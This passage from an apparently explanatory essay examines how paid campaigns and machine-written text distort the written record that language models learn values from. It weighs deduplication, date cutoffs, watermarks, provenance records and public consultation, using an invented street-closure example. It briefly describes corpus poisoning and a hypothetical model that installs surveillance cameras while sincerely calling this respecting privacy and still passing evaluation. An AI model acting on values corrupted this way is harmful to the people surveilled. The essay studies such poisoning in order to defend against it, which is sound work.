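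A learner can also be wrong about what else an author could have written. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, being wrong about a person's options leads a robot to conclude the opposite of the truth. For instance, if residents praised street cameras because criticism was dangerous, a learner that overlooks the censorship will count them as supporters. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds in simulations that using a wrong model of a person does far more harm than irrationality the learner knows about.

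Developers can estimate some traits of contributors from their data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) does this for chatbot users who choose between answers from two models, A and B:

P(user prefers A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer A on the same questions, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 80 per cent and someone chooses A 65 per cent of the time, her η is 0.5. The method then filters out casual users, but it detects only carelessness, not motive, so a paid user who always chose A would look attentive. An honest user whose tastes differed from everyone else's could look careless and be filtered out.

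### What cleaning does to the 1,000 posts

Developers mostly clean a corpus instead of modelling its authors. Some more invented details about the 1,000 posts show how cleaning can go wrong. The campaign paid 20 people to post its 400 texts. A chatbot worded 250 of these separately, and the other 150 were copies of one text. Of the 300 sincere opponents, 100 posted a letter drafted by a shopkeepers' association. Another 60 of these opponents and 60 sincere supporters asked a chatbot to tidy up their own posts.

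| Measure, assuming it works perfectly | Posts in favour | Posts against | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Keep one copy of each repeated text | 551 | 201 | 73% |
| Delete everything a chatbot worded | 390 | 240 | 62% |
| Do both | 241 | 141 | 63% |
| Keep one post per person | 320 | 300 | 52% |
| Keep only the sincere posts | 300 | 300 | 50% |

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, makes the estimate worse here because it deletes the texts from 99 sincere opponents. It works well against campaigns that copy and paste, and it stops a model from memorising their slogans. But it misses a campaign that words each text differently, as the Hanover Institute did with its 124 reports, and cheap chatbots make that easy. It also undercounts people who express agreement by signing a common text, such as tenants who don't have time to write their own letter.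 A developer could keep one copy and record how many accounts posted it, but that number would mean little unless the developer also knew how many people were behind the accounts.

Source weighting gives text from some sites more influence than text from others. It can reduce spam and machine-written text, which is rarer on prominent sites. But a government script copied to an ordinary news site gets that site's weight, and extra weight for Wikipedia also gives more influence to the organised groups that edit it. People who write on obscure blogs and small forums lose influence, and they may be the only people who have written about a village's landlord.

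### Corpora from before late 2022

A developer can avoid most machine-written text by training only on pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This cutoff is easier to enforce for web crawls than for old books, because the crawler records when it stored each page. A copy that Common Crawl made in 2021 can't contain a post from 2023. The cutoff doesn't remove propaganda, advertising or fake reviews that people wrote before then.

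Researchers who train models on historical text have found it hard to enforce a date cutoff when they rely on dates recorded by others. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text meant to date from before 1931. The model still produced information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Library records can misdate modern documents, and old books can contain later introductions and footnotes. The best software for transcribing scanned pages made the problem worse by inserting modern facts.

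Modern views can also return in post-training. Levine and colleagues built their examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks instead of using ready-made chat data. They then used Claude to judge the model's answers, and after this stage an earlier, smaller version of the model answered in lists, like a modern web article. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with their own historical model. Its example answers could use only words from a source passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But a present-day model wrote many of the questions, and present-day models helped choose which examples to keep. A developer who trains a model on a corpus from before 2022 and then uses a current chatbot as the judge will let some of that chatbot's preferences into the model.

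Old text is written by humans, but it also preserves old values. Levine and colleagues warn that their model reflects the culture of its sources and can offend users. An old corpus also mainly preserves the values of people who got into print. Books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7 per cent of the text for the 1913 model, while records of London's criminal court, where servants and market traders gave evidence, supplied 0.07 per cent.

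*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a way to compare old and new moral judgments. The researchers ask the 1930 model 12 questions from long-running opinion surveys and have people predict its answers. But they keep only answers that are coherent, concise and possible to guess, so these can't show how widely people held a view in 1930. Asking a current model to write as if it were living in the past is a poor substitute for the 1930 model. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, text from a modern 72-billion-parameter model missed its target date by 84 years on average, compared with about 13 years for the conversational version of the 1930 model.

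Training only on text written before a 2022 cutoff captures values that are only four years old now, but the gap grows every year. The cutoff leaves out people who were too young to write much by then, and the current views of anyone who has changed their mind since. It also removes nearly everything people have written about how they want chatbots to treat them. Developers would lose less by keeping the old text as a separate reference than by training on it alone. If a model's account of what people want differs between the old text and the new, they can investigate whether the difference comes from a real change in people's views or from machine-generated text.

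### Machine-text filters and watermarks

Deleting everything that a detector flags would remove many of the café owner's invented reviews but miss campaigns that employ human writers. A strict filter could exclude bilingual writers, because detectors raise more false alarms on some pages that mix English with another language. It would also delete Ana's review and the dictated complaints of people who find writing difficult. Someone with dyslexia who complains to her bank through a chatbot has as much to say about fair treatment as someone who writes fluently.

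Watermarks make machine-written text easier to recognise. In a common design, the chatbot uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two groups and slightly favours one of them. A person who doesn't know the key will use the favoured group about half the time. The chance that at least 140 words out of 200 in human writing come from that group is less than one in 100 million. But in a 20-word comment, at least 14 favoured words would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Thorough rewording also makes the watermark harder to detect.

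A developer can use its own watermark to keep its chatbot's output out of its next corpus, which would help with the loops described earlier. To filter out text from other models, it needs their developers to add a watermark and share a way to detect it. Anyone can run an open model without a watermark. Campaigns with a reason to hide will choose such a model, while ordinary users of commercial chatbots will not bother to avoid watermarks. A filter that relied on watermarks could delete Ana's review and keep the campaign's posts.

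### Records of who wrote what

A provenance record is attached to a text and states where the text came from. Such a record could show that Ana made the judgment in her review and a chatbot only worded it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a format for personal archives, such as a diary that an AI assistant reads. The format labels each entry as an observation, quotation, feeling, interpretation, machine-generated passage or stated preference. It also lists the earlier entries that each one derives from, so five summaries of one remark count as one source.

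A digital signature can prove that a particular person vouched for a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. Alpay and Alpay argue this by imagining two worlds in which the same person signs the same sentence, which is true in one and false in the other. The signature is identical in both, so checking it can't distinguish them. A paid author can sign an insincere post, and an author can make a copy look independent by leaving out the link to the earlier text.

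Provenance records would thus help most with honest authors. They could also disadvantage people who need to stay anonymous. If developers gave less weight to unsigned text, an employee's anonymous account of how her manager treats the staff would count for less than her employer's signed press release. Almost no existing text has a provenance record, either.

Proof of personhood limits how many accounts one person can use, but doesn't establish the origin of the text. Each person gets one credential, perhaps after showing a passport or having an eye scanned, and uses it to show a website that they are a distinct person. A well-designed system can do this without revealing their name. In the table, keeping one post per person reduces the campaign from 400 posts to 20 and brings the estimate within two points of the truth. It would also restore the median's protection against exaggeration,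 since one author could no longer report as ten people.

But the credential doesn't show that its holder means what she posts. If the campaign paid 400 residents to post once each, the estimate would return to 70 per cent. People could also sell or lend their credentials, or use them to post a chatbot's opinions. The system would exclude those who have no documents or won't trust an organisation with a scan of their eye. Refugees and people living under repressive governments are likely to be among them, and the record already contains little evidence of what they want.

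### Disclosure of training data

Disclosing a training corpus lets outsiders measure what it contains, as Waight and colleagues did with the scripted news in CulturaX, though it doesn't remove any planted text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial services do not disclose their training data. Outsiders can test those services' models for memorised phrases, but such tests don't reveal how much planted text the corpus contained.

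Even full disclosure would not show which texts shaped an answer. Wührl and colleagues explain that researchers can search a corpus for passages that resemble the answer, but a resemblance doesn't prove that the model relied on them. Estimating the effect of removing a document, as Brazilek and colleagues did for a small model, comes closer to showing which texts mattered. But this takes more computation as the corpus and the model grow, and is impractical when they are large. In one experimental design, developers train separate parts of a model on data from different known owners, so they can see which parts contribute to an answer.

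Disclosure can also help people who plant text. Graf and colleagues could estimate how many comments would reach a corpus because the Allen Institute had published its filters. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing only its list of sources and showing the filters to auditors. Publishing the corpus itself could expose private information that people never expected anyone to collect.

Wührl and colleagues argue for disclosure mainly on behalf of writers, who can't negotiate over work they don't know a company has used. Disclosure also affects the quality of the evidence, not only fairness. They warn that writers with no incentive to publish will contribute less, and that those who remain will include people paid to influence the models.

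### Principles, raters and public consultation

Developers can answer all these difficulties by saying that the corpus need not be accurate, because they set a model's values afterwards. They write principles for its conduct, choose the people who rate its answers, and can consult the public directly.

Much of the reply is right. A random sample of 1,000 residents who answered honestly would put support for closing the street at 50 per cent, give or take 3 points, while a million posts from the unknown mixture would narrow it only to between 40 and 62.5 per cent. Direct consultation is better evidence on any question that somebody thinks to ask, and it can include people who never publish. Written principles are also well suited to firm limits, such as a rule against helping to build a weapon, which should not depend on how many people have posted in favour of weapons. Jeon and colleagues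 similarly point out that designers of self-driving cars may need to enforce some constraints whatever the user seems to prefer.

But a model has to interpret its principles, and it learned what the words mean largely from the corpus. Suppose its principles include respecting people's privacy, and a landlord asks it to set up cameras in a shared hallway. The model has to judge for itself whether tenants would feel watched or reassured. If a security company has filled the record with posts by contented tenants, the model may install the cameras and sincerely describe this as respecting privacy. It would still pass a test of whether it endorses privacy, because the posts don't contradict the principle. Experiments by Tice and colleagues also showed that some dispositions from pretraining last through post-training.

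Each substitute for the record replaces the judgment of people who write with somebody else's. Written principles express what a company's staff consider right, within limits set by its lawyers and customers. Raters follow the company's instructions and compare answers the company chooses. When another model does the rating, its habits pass to the new model, as the lists in talkie's early answers showed. A public consultation gives ordinary people more influence, but the organisers decide what to ask, whom to invite and how to combine the answers.

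Combining raters' answers can erase disagreements that a written record would preserve. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends treating disagreement among raters as information and looking for groups with different preferences. For example, some grieving users may want practical advice about the funeral, while others may want only sympathy. A chatbot that learned the average might offer everyone a little of both. Raters' answers can show that both groups exist, but letters and memoirs by bereaved people are more likely to explain why advice that comforts one person can hurt another.

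Developers can therefore use written principles and consultation instead of the record to decide what a model should do, but the model still needs the record as its main source of knowledge about people's lives. These methods can also help to correct the record. If an honest survey finds that 50 per cent of residents support closing the street, while 70 per cent of posts do, the earlier formula gives the campaign's share of posts as (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 40 per cent. This assumes that sincere posters resemble the people who answered the survey, and that nobody else distorted the posts. Where those assumptions hold, a developer can use one survey question to estimate how far to discount the same campaign's posts on matters the survey did not cover, such as whether the street should reopen to delivery vans at night.
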